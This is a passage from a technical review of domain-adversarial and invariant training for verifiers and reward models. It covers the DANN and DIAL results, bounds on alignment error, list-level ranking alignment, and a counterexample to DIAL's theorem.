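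The only text dataset was CivilComments, where a small language model recognises toxic comments. Accuracy was 86.8% for source-only training, 86.6% for DANN and 86.9% for CDAN. Adjusting the final probabilities, which takes seconds, raised these to 89.1%, 88.8% and 89.0%. The adjustment added about two points in each case, while alignment made almost no difference.

Adjusting a verifier's probabilities also carries risk, because it requires an estimate of the target proportions. Garg and colleagues estimate these with a version of the same confusion-matrix method. They knew that its assumption doesn't strictly hold on their data, but the adjustment usually helped anyway. In the example of the subtler mistakes, however, it would do harm. Suppose a verifier trained on balanced data gives a solution a 10% chance of being correct. Adjusting for the 80% pass rate raises this to 31%, so the verifier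 still rejects the solution, but adjusting for the estimated 97.6% raises it to 82%, so the verifier accepts it.

### Choosing settings without target labels

DANN requires choosing a weight α, a learning rate, a stopping point and which layer to align, and Wu and colleagues' method adds β. A developer would normally keep the values that do best on held-out labelled data, but here the target domain has no labelled data.

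Source accuracy is a poor substitute. It tends to favour a small α, and it can keep rising while target accuracy falls, as happened with the digit classifiers. The discriminator's error is no better, since features that encode nothing reduce a discriminator to chance. Neither measure distinguishes the verifier that judges length from the one that judges soundness, so choosing settings requires the same information that training lacks.

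Most published work has avoided the problem by using target labels to select models. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) reviewed 49 papers from leading conferences, 35 of which had official code. The code for 30 of those 35 selected models using the full target labels. Six papers reported using one of three methods that work without target labels, but the code for five of them used the labels anyway.

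Musgrave and colleagues then reran algorithms from 20 papers on 19 image tasks, giving every algorithm the same search of 100 random settings per task. They first selected models using target labels. On Office-31, accuracy averaged 81.3% without adaptation, 86.7% with DANN and 88.7% with the best method. On Office-Home, it averaged 62.6%, 65.7% and 69.8%. Papers from 2021 had reported leads over DANN of up to 15.7 points on a single Office-31 task and 20.3 on a single Office-Home task. With equal tuning, the largest leads were 5.6 and 7.9 points. Several algorithms did worse on average than no adaptation.

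The *DomainBed* study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) is an earlier example of the same thing. It concerns domain generalization, where the learner sees no target data, labelled or unlabelled. Garg and colleagues cite it when they explain that their source-only models beat previously published ones because every method got the same careful design choices.

Musgrave and colleagues' next step was to select models without target labels. They tried three scores:

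- Information maximisation (IM) favours models whose predictions on the target are individually confident and spread over all the classes.
- Deep embedded validation (DEV) computes the loss on source examples, giving more weight to those that look like target examples.
- Soft neighbourhood density (SND) favours models that place each target example close to many others.

They discarded every model whose source accuracy was less than 98% of the unadapted model's. Even then, the model with the best IM score was less accurate on the target than the best available model, by an average of 13.9 points across 11 tasks. For the model with the best DEV score, the average gap was 14.8 points. The model with the best SND score was no better than random guessing on any task, apparently because a network that maps all inputs to one cluster gets a high SND score.

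These losses include the effect of choosing the wrong algorithm. With the algorithm fixed as DANN, the average loss was 9.3 points with IM, 5.5 with DEV and 11.5 with SND, and it varied widely from task to task. DANN's average gain over no adaptation was 5.4 points on Office-31 and 3.1 on Office-Home, so poor selection could easily cancel it.

Garg and colleagues found a smaller drop in accuracy on their own tasks. Deciding when to stop training by source accuracy instead of target accuracy lowered target accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data, and the drop grew with the change in label proportions. Later benchmarks, such as *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024), include realistic model selection in the test.

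Musgrave and colleagues remark that the time and money spent on unreliable selection might be better spent on labelling target data. This is good advice for a verifier whenever grading is possible. With 200 graded outputs, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of under 3 percentage points, which is small compared with the losses above.

### Pretrained language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. A verifier normally starts from a language model already trained on a great deal of text, including text like the new generator's, so alignment may help less.

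In *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Wright and Augenstein (2020) tested domain-adversarial training on two pretrained language models, DistilBERT and BERT. One task was to classify Amazon reviews as favourable or unfavourable, training on three types of product and testing on a fourth. The other was to spot rumours in tweets about one news event after training on tweets about four others. They attached the discriminator to either the last layer or a middle one.

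| | Reviews (accuracy) | Rumours (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 89.5 | 62.3 |
| with discriminator, middle layer | 89.6 | 61.7 |
| with discriminator, last layer | 89.3 | 61.4 |
| BERT | 91.0 | 63.3 |
| with discriminator, middle layer | 90.8 | 62.8 |
| with discriminator, last layer | 90.6 | 62.5 |

Plots of DistilBERT's features showed that adversarial training changed them, but accuracy hardly changed. Differences in label proportions can't explain this result on the reviews, because exactly half the reviews for each product type were favourable. Wright and Augenstein suggest that large pretrained models are already fairly robust across domains. But they gave the adversarial loss a weight of only 0.003, so a larger weight might have had a larger effect, good or bad.

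In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models. They took text embeddings from frozen Qwen3-Embedding models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, from RoBERTa, and from FinBERT, a model with extra pretraining on financial text. They trained only a small network on top, using labelled restaurant and product reviews. The targets were film reviews and financial news, again classified as positive or negative. They compared DANN, MMD and a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together source examples with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. The contrastive loss uses no target data, so it doesn't align the domains.

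On film reviews, which resemble the training data, adaptation was useless. Without it, F1 was between 0.86 and 0.93. No combination of losses raised it by more than 0.003, and some lowered it by 0.02 or more. On financial news, the results varied much more:

| F1 on financial news | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
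| DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
| Contrastive | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
| All three | 0.537 | 0.689 | 0.428 | 0.763 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that alignment helps when the frozen model doesn't cover the target domain and can hurt when it does. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The financial test set has only 93 examples, and all results except the 8B model's come from single runs. The drop in FinBERT's score with DANN corresponds to about ten examples. The smallest model also started from a very low score, considering that a classifier that labeled every example negative would score about 0.28.

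The order of training mattered more than the choice of loss. When Tran and colleagues used all three losses to adapt the 8B model first to film reviews and then to financial news, it scored 0.944 instead of 0.428. They ran RoBERTa only with this two-stage training, and it scored 0.748 on financial news, so their results don't show whether adaptation helped it.

They attribute FinBERT's worse performance under DANN to the removal of useful financial features. The difference in label proportions may also have contributed. About 49% of the training reviews were positive, compared with 61% of the financial examples, so perfect alignment would force a joint error of at least 12%.

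A verifier built on a capable language model is probably closer to the FinBERT and film-review cases than to the smallest Qwen3 model on financial news. If so, DANN would help it little and could make it worse, though judging sentiment is far easier than judging a proof.

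## Does the bound apply to scores, preferences and rankings?

When two generators have pass rates of 30% and 80%, perfect alignment forces a verifier's error rates on them to add up to at least 50%. This bound applies directly when a developer uses the verifier to accept or reject single outputs. A similar limit applies to the accuracy of a reward model's scores. But many systems use only the order of the scores, for example to return the best of several solutions, and alignment doesn't have to cause any errors in that order.

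### Scores that can't rise

A reward model computes its score r̂ from the features Z. If Z has the same distribution for old and new outputs, so does r̂. The two generators then get the same mean score, the same spread of scores and the same share of outputs above any threshold, even if the new generator's outputs are better on average.

The short proof for verdicts also works for scores. Let r be the true reward, m_S and m_T its means in the source and the target, and m̂ the mean score, which is the same in both:

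E_S|r̂ − r| + E_T|r̂ − r| ≥ |m̂ − m_S| + |m̂ − m_T| ≥ |m_T − m_S|

So the mean absolute errors add up to at least the improvement in mean reward.

Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proves a stronger version for predictions about two groups of people. For root-mean-square errors, it is

RMSE_S + RMSE_T ≥ W₂(r_S, r_T)

W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances and then takes the square root. It depends on the whole distribution of true rewards, so alignment can force errors even when the means are equal. If both generators' rewards are normally distributed around the same mean, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the errors add up to at least 1. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020) derives a related increase in error for predictors that are told which group an input belongs to.

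For a verifier that outputs a probability of correctness, the true reward is 0 or 1. If the old generator's pass rate is 30% and the new one's is 80%, Zhao's inequality implies that the verifier's mean squared errors on the two generators add up to at least 0.25. A verifier can reach this minimum. Suppose 30% of each generator's outputs have features that occur only with correct answers, 20% have features that occur only with wrong answers, and the remaining 50% have features that occur with wrong answers from the old generator and correct answers from the new one. A verifier that outputs 1, 0 and 0.5 for these three groups has a mean squared error of 0.125 on each generator.

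The error can also be a constant offset for each generator. In another of Zhao's examples, recast here for two generators, true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −1 for the old generator and +1 for the new one. The best aligned model scores every old output 1 too high and every new output 1 too low. A model trained only on the old labels would score the old outputs exactly right and every new one 2 too low. Both models still rank each generator's outputs correctly.

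### Loosening the alignment

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, work out how this cost changes when the features reveal a little about the domain. Pool equal numbers of outputs from both generators, and let A be 0 for an old output and 1 for a new one. Let ρ be the correlation between A and the true reward. If the features give no help in predicting A, then every label head h has

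E[(r − h(Z))²] ≥ ρ² · Var(r)

This holds because h(Z) is then uncorrelated with A, so the whole covariance between A and the reward remains in the error. ρ² is the share of the variance in rewards that comes from the difference between the generators' means. In the example with means of −1 and +1, the pooled variance is 2 and that difference accounts for half of it, so the mean squared error is at least 1. The best aligned model is off by 1 on every output, so its mean squared error is exactly 1.

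Now let α be the share of the variance in A that the features explain. For α between 0 and ρ², and taking ρ as positive, their theorem rearranges to

E[(r − h(Z))²] ≥ Var(r) · ( ρ√(1 − α) − √((1 − ρ²)α) )²

In the same example, this gives:

| α | Lowest possible mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0 |

The last bit of alignment raises the lower bound by far the most. At α = 0.10, the best discriminator might, for instance, give every output either a 34% or a 66% chance of coming from the new generator, which is weak evidence. Yet the lower bound is already 60% below its value at perfect alignment. This is a reason to use a small adversarial weight, though the table shows only what the best features could achieve. Zhao, Dan and colleagues prove that suitable features exist when the underlying features are Gaussian. They leave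 open the case of one discrete and one continuous variable, which applies here because A has only two values and rewards are continuous. Even if the best features exist, a developer who has only old labels may not find them.

Alignment adds little error when the groups hardly differ. Zhao trained a network on law-school records with an increasing penalty on the Wasserstein distance between two groups' features. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the groups' predictions fell from 0.296 to 0.048, while the sum of their errors was 0.069 both without the penalty and at its strongest. At a moderate setting the sum was 0.059, perhaps because the method also limits the size of the network's weights. Zhao, Dan and colleagues use a version of this task that predicts undergraduate grades. Gender explains only about 3% of the variance in that version, so perfect alignment would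 force a mean squared error of only about 0.001. Aligning features across two generators of very different quality would force a much larger error.

### When only differences count

An offset is harmless if the system only compares outputs for the same prompt. Adding 2 to the score of every candidate solution doesn't change which one has the highest score.

Much of current reinforcement learning compares outputs in this way. The policy writes a group of outputs to one prompt, and training uses each output's advantage, meaning how much better it scored than the group. *VERPO* (2026) computes this as

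advantage of output i = R_i − mean of R over the group

where R is the reward. A constant added to every reward in the group cancels. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes that most algorithms of this family rely on such an advantage and differ mainly in how they process it. Some also divide by the group's standard deviation, which removes a common scale factor as well. *VERPO* doesn't.

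Centring can't correct mistakes about individual outputs. Suppose the new generator writes ten solutions to a problem, eight of them correct, and an aligned verifier accepts three of the correct ones and rejects the other seven solutions. The mean reward is 0.3. The three accepted solutions get an advantage of 0.7, but the five rejected correct solutions get −0.3, the same as the two wrong ones. Training then pushes the policy away from five of its eight correct solutions.

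The offset also matters whenever a system compares scores across generators. With aligned scores, a developer who tracks the mean score to see whether training is working would see no improvement, and the model could not help choose between the old generator and the new one. If someone draws one output from each at random, each is equally likely to score higher. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (2019) calls this condition pairwise statistical parity and points out that it ignores the training labels. In the example with means of −1 and +1, the new output is truly better in 92% of such pairs, so the model gets at least 42% of them wrong.

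### Preference pairs in random order

For a reward model trained on preferences, the input is a prompt with two responses, a and b, and the label is 1 if people preferred a. The standard Bradley–Terry model predicts

P(a preferred to b) = σ( r̂(a) − r̂(b) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

If the developer randomizes the order of the responses in each pair, the label has a 50% chance of being 1 in every domain, however good the generator is. The label distributions are then identical across domains, so the lower bound is zero, and aligning the features of whole pairs does not force this kind of error.

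Alignment can still match the wrong pairs. In the earlier example, the old generator's correct solutions were long and its wrong ones short, and the reverse was true for the new generator. Suppose each pair has one correct and one wrong solution from the same generator, in random order. If a reward model keeps only length, its features are perfectly aligned, because "long, short" and "short, long" are equally common in both domains. But the model learns from the old pairs to prefer the longer solution, which is correct for all of them and wrong for every new pair.

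Balanced labels don't remove the dependence on the policy either. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting one depends on which policy generated the responses. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can agree with all three preferences. Which preference the best-fitting scores contradict depends on how often the policy generates each response.

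A developer can also align single responses while training on pairs. Wu and Choudhury (2025) do this in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* by pooling preferred and rejected responses. With perfect alignment, single responses have the same score distribution in both domains, but the reward model can still order every pair correctly.

### A perfect ranking with aligned features

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly, not predict how often people would prefer one to another. By that standard, a difference in pass rates does not necessarily cause harm. The following example is based on reasoning from the definitions, not on an experiment.

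Suppose the representation is a single number z, uniform on (0, 1) for both generators, so alignment is perfect. The old generator's outputs are correct when z > 0.7 and the new generator's when z > 0.2, so their pass rates are 30% and 80%. We can think of z as an output's percentile within its own generator, so the median output is wrong for the old generator but correct for the new one.

A verifier that gives verdicts needs a cutoff on z, and no single cutoff separates correct outputs from wrong ones for both generators. With any cutoff between 0.2 and 0.7, its two error rates add up to exactly 50%. But a verifier that uses z as its score ranks every correct output above every wrong one from the same generator. So if it picks the highest-scoring of several solutions from one generator, it returns a correct one whenever there is one.

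However, the old labels don't lead training to this ranking. Every old output below 0.7 is wrong, so the labels don't indicate how to order outputs between 0.2 and 0.7, or whether to rank them above outputs below 0.2.

Three verifiers that rank the old outputs perfectly can therefore perform very differently on the new ones. All three rank outputs with z above 0.7 highest. Below 0.7, one verifier's scores increase as z increases, another's stay constant, and the third's decrease. The table assumes that the solutions are independent draws from the new generator and that ties are broken at random.

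| Scores below 0.7 | Correct output ranked above wrong one | Best of 4 is wrong | Best of 16 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise with z | 100% | 0.2% | almost never |
| Constant | 69% | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| Fall with z | 37.5% | 17.8% | 0.3% |

For comparison, a solution picked at random is wrong 20% of the time. With 16 solutions, even the third verifier does well, because at least one solution almost always falls above 0.7, where the old labels determine the order. But it would be a poor source of rewards for reinforcement learning, which uses the scores of all the outputs, not just the top one.

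Real labels may contain more information than those in the example. If old solutions at 0.6 are occasionally correct and those at 0.3 almost never are, the labels are evidence for the right order. Partial credit for wrong solutions, or human preferences between them, would also help. The example also assumes that alignment has matched the best new outputs with the best old ones, which even perfect alignment doesn't guarantee.

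### Aligning whole lists

So far, alignment has meant matching the features of single outputs, pooled over all prompts. Xian and colleagues call this item-level alignment and argue that it's the wrong kind for ranking, because a ranker only has to order the items within a list. List-level alignment instead matches the distribution of whole lists. In their work, a list is a search query with its candidate passages, and for a verifier it would be a prompt with all its outputs.

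The difference matters because a ranker's scores need not be comparable between lists. Suppose the old generator writes two solutions to each of two problems, and the model's single feature, which is also its score, is as follows:

| | Wrong solution | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Old generator, problem 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Old generator, problem 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New generator, problem 1 | 3 | 2 |
| New generator, problem 2 | 1 | 4 |

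The items have the same features in both domains, even within each label, so item-level alignment is perfect. But the model ranks the new generator's wrong solution to problem 1 above the correct one. List-level alignment would rule this out, since no old list contains both features 2 and 3. It would still allow a new list in which the wrong solution has feature 2 and the correct one has feature 1, so it can still match the wrong outputs.

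Xian and colleagues prove an upper bound for list-level alignment, which they describe as the first of its kind for ranking:

R_T(h∘g) ≤ R_S(h∘g) + 4(L_u·L_y·L_g + B·n·L_h) · W₁(P_S(Z), P_T(Z)) + λ*_g

Here Z represents a whole list of n items, and the risk R is the gap between the best attainable value of a ranking metric, whose maximum is B, and the value the model's ranking achieves. The constants L limit how fast the metric, the true scores, the inverse of the feature map and the label head can change. The proof assumes that the inverse of the feature map exists within each domain and that the model draws its ranking at random, favouring items with high scores. The draw is random because a ranking produced by ordinary sorting can change abruptly when a score changes slightly.

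The bound is more useful for choosing what to align than as a guarantee. Reciprocal rank, a common metric, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant item, so it never exceeds 1. With 31 items per list and L_h = 1, the factor in front of the distance is at least 124, so once the distance exceeds about 0.008, the bound is above 1 and gives no information. The last term is again the lowest joint risk on these features, which depends on target labels.

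Xian and colleagues tested the method on search. A keyword search retrieved 1,000 passages for each query, and RankT5, a language model with 250 million parameters, reordered them. The labelled source was MS MARCO, a collection of web queries and passages. The targets were news articles (Robust04), research on COVID-19 (TREC-COVID) and biomedical articles (BioASQ). These had no training queries, so another language model wrote queries from their passages.

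The list-level discriminator was a transformer that took all the feature vectors of a list as input at once, and its output did not depend on their order. The item-level discriminator took one vector at a time. The table gives mean average precision, which is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top. "Synthetic labels" means training on the generated queries and treating each as relevant to the passage it came from.

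| | No adaptation | Item-level | List-level | Synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 | 0.276 | 0.282 | 0.290 | 0.269 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.308 | 0.309 | 0.319 | 0.318 |
| BioASQ | 0.501 | 0.478 | 0.519 | 0.514 |

List-level alignment was best on all three, though by small margins, and item-level alignment clearly hurt results on BioASQ. Giving the item-level method a transformer discriminator didn't consistently improve it, so the discriminator's design doesn't explain the difference.

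On a fourth target, a collection of tweets, however, list-level alignment lowered the score from 0.151 to 0.146, while plain keyword search scored 0.174. Xian and colleagues suspect that tweets were too different from web pages for training to match the passages correctly. Adding the synthetic labels raised the score to 0.155, possibly because they tied some target passages to the right source passages. On a web-search dataset of numerical features, item-level alignment scored 0.560, nearly as high as list-level alignment at 0.563, and the model without adaptation scored 0.546. The tuning was also generous, because they used target labels to choose the learning rate.

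For a verifier, the main limitation is that every training list, in both domains, contained one passage treated as relevant and 30 sampled passages treated as irrelevant. The equivalent of the pass rate was therefore always 1 in 31, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the pass rate rises from 30% to 80%. A difference in that rate also can't explain the harm on BioASQ.

If source lists contain duplicate passages, alignment can map distinct target passages to the same features. Xian and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing the source lists' irrelevant passages from lower in the search results. A verifier could lose information in the same way if an old generator repeats itself on easy problems.

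The lower bound for verdicts still applies under list-level alignment, because lists with the same distribution also have items with the same distribution. For rankings, Xian and colleagues leave open whether a similar lower bound exists when true scores are distributed differently across domains, and none seems to have appeared since. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) gives another upper bound for ranking under distribution shift, consisting of the error on training pairs plus a measure of the shift.

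From the definitions, pass rates alone don't seem to be enough to give a lower bound on ranking error. Suppose the features of a list are the true positions of its n outputs, from best to worst, with ties broken alphabetically. If the outputs come in random order and no two are identical, every arrangement of the positions is equally likely for both generators, whatever their pass rates. The features are then perfectly aligned, and the ranking has no errors. A lower bound would need a further assumption, such as a limit on what the feature map can compute. But a developer can't compute these features for the new generator without already knowing which of its outputs are correct.

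## What happened when reward models were trained to be invariant?

Wu and Choudhury's DIAL is the most direct test of domain-invariant training on reward models. It usually beat training on source labels alone, but mostly in tests where the mix of good and bad responses was nearly the same across domains. Other researchers have trained reward models to ignore a named attribute, such as length or flattery. That is a different kind of invariance, so its success is weak evidence about whether invariance to the generator works.

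### How DIAL works

DIAL starts from Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google, and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with two heads that each output a single number. One is a linear reward head, which gives the score r̂. The other is a critic, like the one in Shen and colleagues' method, which estimates the Wasserstein distance between the features of source and target responses.

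For the labelled preference pairs, DIAL uses the standard Bradley–Terry loss:

L_pref = mean over source pairs of [ −log σ( r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected) ) ]

The domain loss, L_dist, is the critic's estimate of the distance. In each round, the critic takes three steps to raise L_dist. The language model and the reward head then take one step to lower L_pref + 0.01 · L_dist.

Nothing in the training tells DIAL which target responses are the good ones.

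### Four transfers

Wu and Choudhury tried four kinds of transfer. In the transfer between languages, the source was English questions and pairs of answers from three Reddit forums, and the target was the same text machine-translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. In the transfer from clean to noisy text, a larger Gemma model rewrote Reddit posts in formal English for the source, and the original posts were the target. In the few-shot transfer, the source was 10 labelled pairs from a safety dataset, and the target was 130,000 unlabelled examples from the same dataset. In the last transfer, the source was fragments of student arguments, about 10 to 100 words long, and the target was whole essays of about 200 to 600 words.

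The table shows the share of pairs each model ordered correctly, except in the last column, which shows the Pearson correlation with human scores. The first two columns are averages over forums and languages. Two of the baselines add a text loss, which trains the model to predict the words of either the preferred source responses or the target data.

| | Between languages | Clean to noisy | 10 examples to full set | Fragments to essays |
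|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.629 | 0.408 |
| Source labels only | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.845 | 0.516 |
| Source labels, text loss on source | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.748 | 0.567 |
| Source labels, text loss on target | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.733 | 0.567 |
| DIAL | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.920 | 0.577 |
| Target labels | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.999 | 0.857 |

In transfer between languages, DIAL did as well as a model trained on target labels. It beat source-only training in eight of the nine combinations of forum and language. In the ninth, source-only training already matched the model trained on target labels. DIAL's few-shot accuracy depended on which 10 examples it got, and was 0.852, 0.965 and 0.943 with the three sets.

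DIAL's result on the essays is weak. Its correlation of 0.577 closes less than a fifth of the gap between source-only training (0.516) and training on target labels (0.857). That correlation is only 0.010 above the two baselines with a text loss, which is less than the variation between seeds, and DIAL's rank correlation is slightly below both.

Wu and Choudhury think that essays differ too much from fragments for DIAL to align them well. The two sets of labels don't seem to conflict, because a model trained on both reached 0.860 on the essays. DIAL probably had no good way to match essays with their corresponding fragments.

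### The mix of good and bad responses

In the other three transfers, the target is more or less the source in another form. The Korean answers are translations of the English ones, the formal posts are rewrites of the informal ones, and the 10 labelled examples come from the same dataset as the unlabelled ones. A helpful answer normally stays helpful in translation, so response quality has nearly the same distribution in both domains.

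Preference pairs also give both domains the same share of preferred responses, one half, because each pair adds one preferred and one rejected response to the pool. With equal shares, the lower bound on the joint error is zero. Alignment only has to remove differences in language or spelling, which should have little effect on the reward.

Plots of DIAL's features suggest that it also matched the right responses. In the transfer from English to Korean, preferred answers in both languages formed one cluster and rejected answers formed another. With source-only training, the preferred and rejected Korean answers stayed mixed.

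These results are useful to a developer who wants a reward model in another language. They are weak evidence about a policy in training, because the share of good responses grows as a policy improves, and none of these three transfers includes such a change.

### A shortcut that alignment removed, and one it wouldn't

Wu and Choudhury also tested whether DIAL could remove a shortcut. The task was to pick the odd one out of five foods, such as an apple among four desserts. If the source lists always contain four desserts and one other food, a reward model can succeed by preferring whatever isn't a dessert. That rule can't pick out the fruit on a target list of four sauces and a fruit, because none of the five is a dessert.

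Across 20 combinations of source and target category, a model trained only on source labels picked the right item 31.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. DIAL picked it 55.9% of the time and did better on every combination. The gain was largest with snacks as the source and sauces as the target, where accuracy rose from 24.8% to 68.3%.

Alignment could help here because the shortcut predicts the domain. Most items in the source lists are desserts and few in the target lists are, so the critic can use a "dessert" feature to separate the domains, and training then weakens that feature. The share of correct answers, however, is one in five in both domains.

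Wu and Choudhury themselves describe a case where this would fail. The odd item is always a vegetable among fruits in the source domain and a fruit among vegetables in the target. A model could align the two domains and still learn the rule "not a fruit", which would wrongly pick a vegetable from every target list.

The reason is the same as for the verifier that judged solutions by their length. If the training pool contains one right and one wrong answer per list, half of the answers are fruit in both domains, so the critic does not penalize a "fruit" feature. The proposed remedy, more varied target data, would help if it made fruit rarer in the target than in the source, but a developer has little control over what a policy writes.

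### Realigning the reward model to a changing policy

One experiment closely resembles the problem of a drifting generator. It uses XSTest, a set of questions that a model should either answer or refuse, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Wu and Choudhury used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an instruction-tuned Gemma-2b policy on 227 of these prompts for 20 epochs.

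In the baseline, the reward model learned from a fixed set of preference pairs and then stayed the same. With DIAL, each epoch ended with a realignment:

```
train the reward model on the old preference pairs

for each epoch:
  train the policy for one epoch against the reward model
  let the policy write one response to every prompt
  run DIAL with the old pairs as labelled source
    and the new responses as unlabelled target
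```

The true reward was the policy's accuracy in complying or refusing when it should, as judged by a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. Over three seeds, the policy trained with DIAL improved faster than the baseline and did better on a held-out evaluation set. This is encouraging because realignment used no new labels.

The experiment is also small, and the DIAL and baseline runs differ in more than alignment. In the DIAL runs, the learning rates of the policy, value model and reward model halved every five epochs because training was otherwise less stable. Wu and Choudhury report that the same schedule did not improve the baseline, so it is less likely to explain the gain.

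A more serious problem is that DIAL keeps training the reward model on the old pairs after every epoch, while the baseline gets no further training. The extra training could account for some of the improvement. A run with the same updates but a weight of zero on the domain loss would have separated the effect of the extra training from that of the domain loss.

There was also no comparison with the usual remedy of retraining on fresh human labels for the current policy's responses, which *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes. Wu and Choudhury argue that doing this repeatedly is often impractical with human annotators. On XSTest, though, a language model did the grading and could judge 227 responses per epoch cheaply, so the comparison would have been easy to run.

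The pass rate matters here in a way it didn't in the transfers. Suppose half the responses in the old pairs handle the question properly, and the policy's share of proper responses rises to 80%. If the features were perfectly aligned, a score threshold that separates the old responses without error would wrongly reject at least 30 of every 100 new ones.

The experiment shows no such damage. Perhaps alignment was too loose to cause it, or the policy's pass rate didn't change enough. Zhao, Dan and colleagues found that the last bit of alignment does the most harm, so a small weight on the domain loss may avoid most of it. Testing these explanations would require the acceptance rate and the true pass rate after each realignment, as well as the policy's learning curves.

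Ackermann and colleagues instead correct for the same drift by reweighting the old comparisons towards what the current policy writes. This doesn't require the features of old and new responses to have the same distribution, so a better policy can get higher scores on average.

### Does DIAL's theorem hold?

Wu and Choudhury support DIAL with an upper bound on its target error. Let ε be the mean of σ( r̂(worse) − r̂(better) ) over preference pairs, and let K limit how fast r̂ can change as its input changes. Their Theorem 1 then simplifies to

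ε_T ≤ ε_S + (K/2) · W₁(μ_S, μ_T)

where μ_S and μ_T are the distributions of single prompts with their responses. If this were true, a developer could guarantee a low target error from quantities that need no target labels.

Comparable bounds, such as Shen and colleagues' Wasserstein bound, have another term, the best joint error λ*. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) gives a bound that compares only the distributions of inputs and needs λ*. It also gives a bound without λ*, but that one uses the distance between joint distributions of inputs and labels, which nobody can measure without target labels.

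DIAL's theorem uses inputs alone and has no λ*. The following account of why is a reading of the proof, not a published correction.

The proof begins with a pair of responses y and y′ and the function

g(x, y, y′) = σ( r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′) )

It correctly shows that g changes at a rate of at most K/2. It then averages g over the rival response y′ to get a function h(x, y) of a single response, and compares the mean of h in the source and target domains. The Wasserstein distance limits the difference between these means if h is the same function in both domains.

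But h is a different function in each domain, because it averages over rival responses from that domain. A mediocre answer beats most of a weak generator's answers and loses to most of a strong generator's, so its h depends on which generator wrote the rivals. Comparing the distributions of whole pairs would avoid this problem, as list-level alignment does for lists, but DIAL's critic takes only single responses as input.

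The proof also drops the true reward. The error depends on which response is better, but g contains only the learned reward. Treating y as any response from the domain loses the information about whether y was the better or the worse of the two.

The inequality can fail, as in an example with a single prompt and numbers standing for responses. In every old pair, the responses are 0 and 1, and 1 is better. In every new pair, they are 0.01 and 1.01, and 0.01 is better. The reward model r̂(y) = 10y orders every old pair correctly, with an error close to 0, and every new pair wrongly, with an error close to 1. Here K is 10 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.01, so the theorem would limit the target error to about 5%.

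With K = 10, no reward model can do well on both kinds of pair, and the best joint error is about 0.95. Adding this joint error to the bound would make the inequality true again, but the bound would then be useless as a guarantee.

The theorem also uses the distance between raw inputs, which training can't change. It would justify DIAL only if it held for the distance between features instead, and the length example shows that it doesn't.

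This doesn't undermine the experiments, but it means DIAL's low source error and small distance don't guarantee anything about a new target. Its successes depend on properties of the tasks that the theorem leaves out.

### Ignoring a named attribute

Developers often know which shortcut worries them, and can train a reward model to ignore it directly. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define this goal precisely. If V is the attribute and X(v) is the text as it would have been with V = v, a predictor r̂ is counterfactually invariant to V when

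r̂(X(v)) = r̂(X(v′)) for all v and v′

For length, this means that making an answer longer without changing anything else would not change its score. Datasets rarely contain both versions of an answer, so Veitch and colleagues derive a condition that an invariant score must meet in ordinary data. The score must be independent of V, either overall or only within each label, depending on how the data arose.

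| How V and the label come to be associated | Example | r̂ is independent of V |
|---|---|---|
| The label influences the text | A reviewer decides on a star rating and writes a text to explain it | within each label |
| The text influences the label, and a hidden cause affects both V and the label | Book reviewers are more upbeat, and book buyers hand out more "helpful" votes | overall |
| The text influences the label, and the choice of data creates the association | A dataset leaves out most of the long answers that people disliked | within each label |

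The last row also assumes that the association is purely spurious, meaning that the parts of the text that V doesn't affect are enough to predict the label once V is known.

Preference data mostly has the structure of the last two rows, since people read the responses and then choose. The right condition then depends on why people in the dataset seem to prefer long answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example of a hidden cause. Medical experts ask about niche topics, which leads to jargon-heavy answers, and they also like such answers more than other users do.

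Either condition can become a training penalty. Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, MMD, between the scores of texts with different values of V. The overall penalty compares all texts, and the conditional penalty compares texts with the same label:

overall: MMD( P(r̂ | V=0), P(r̂ | V=1) )

conditional: sum over y of MMD( P(r̂ | V=0, Y=y), P(r̂ | V=1, Y=y) )

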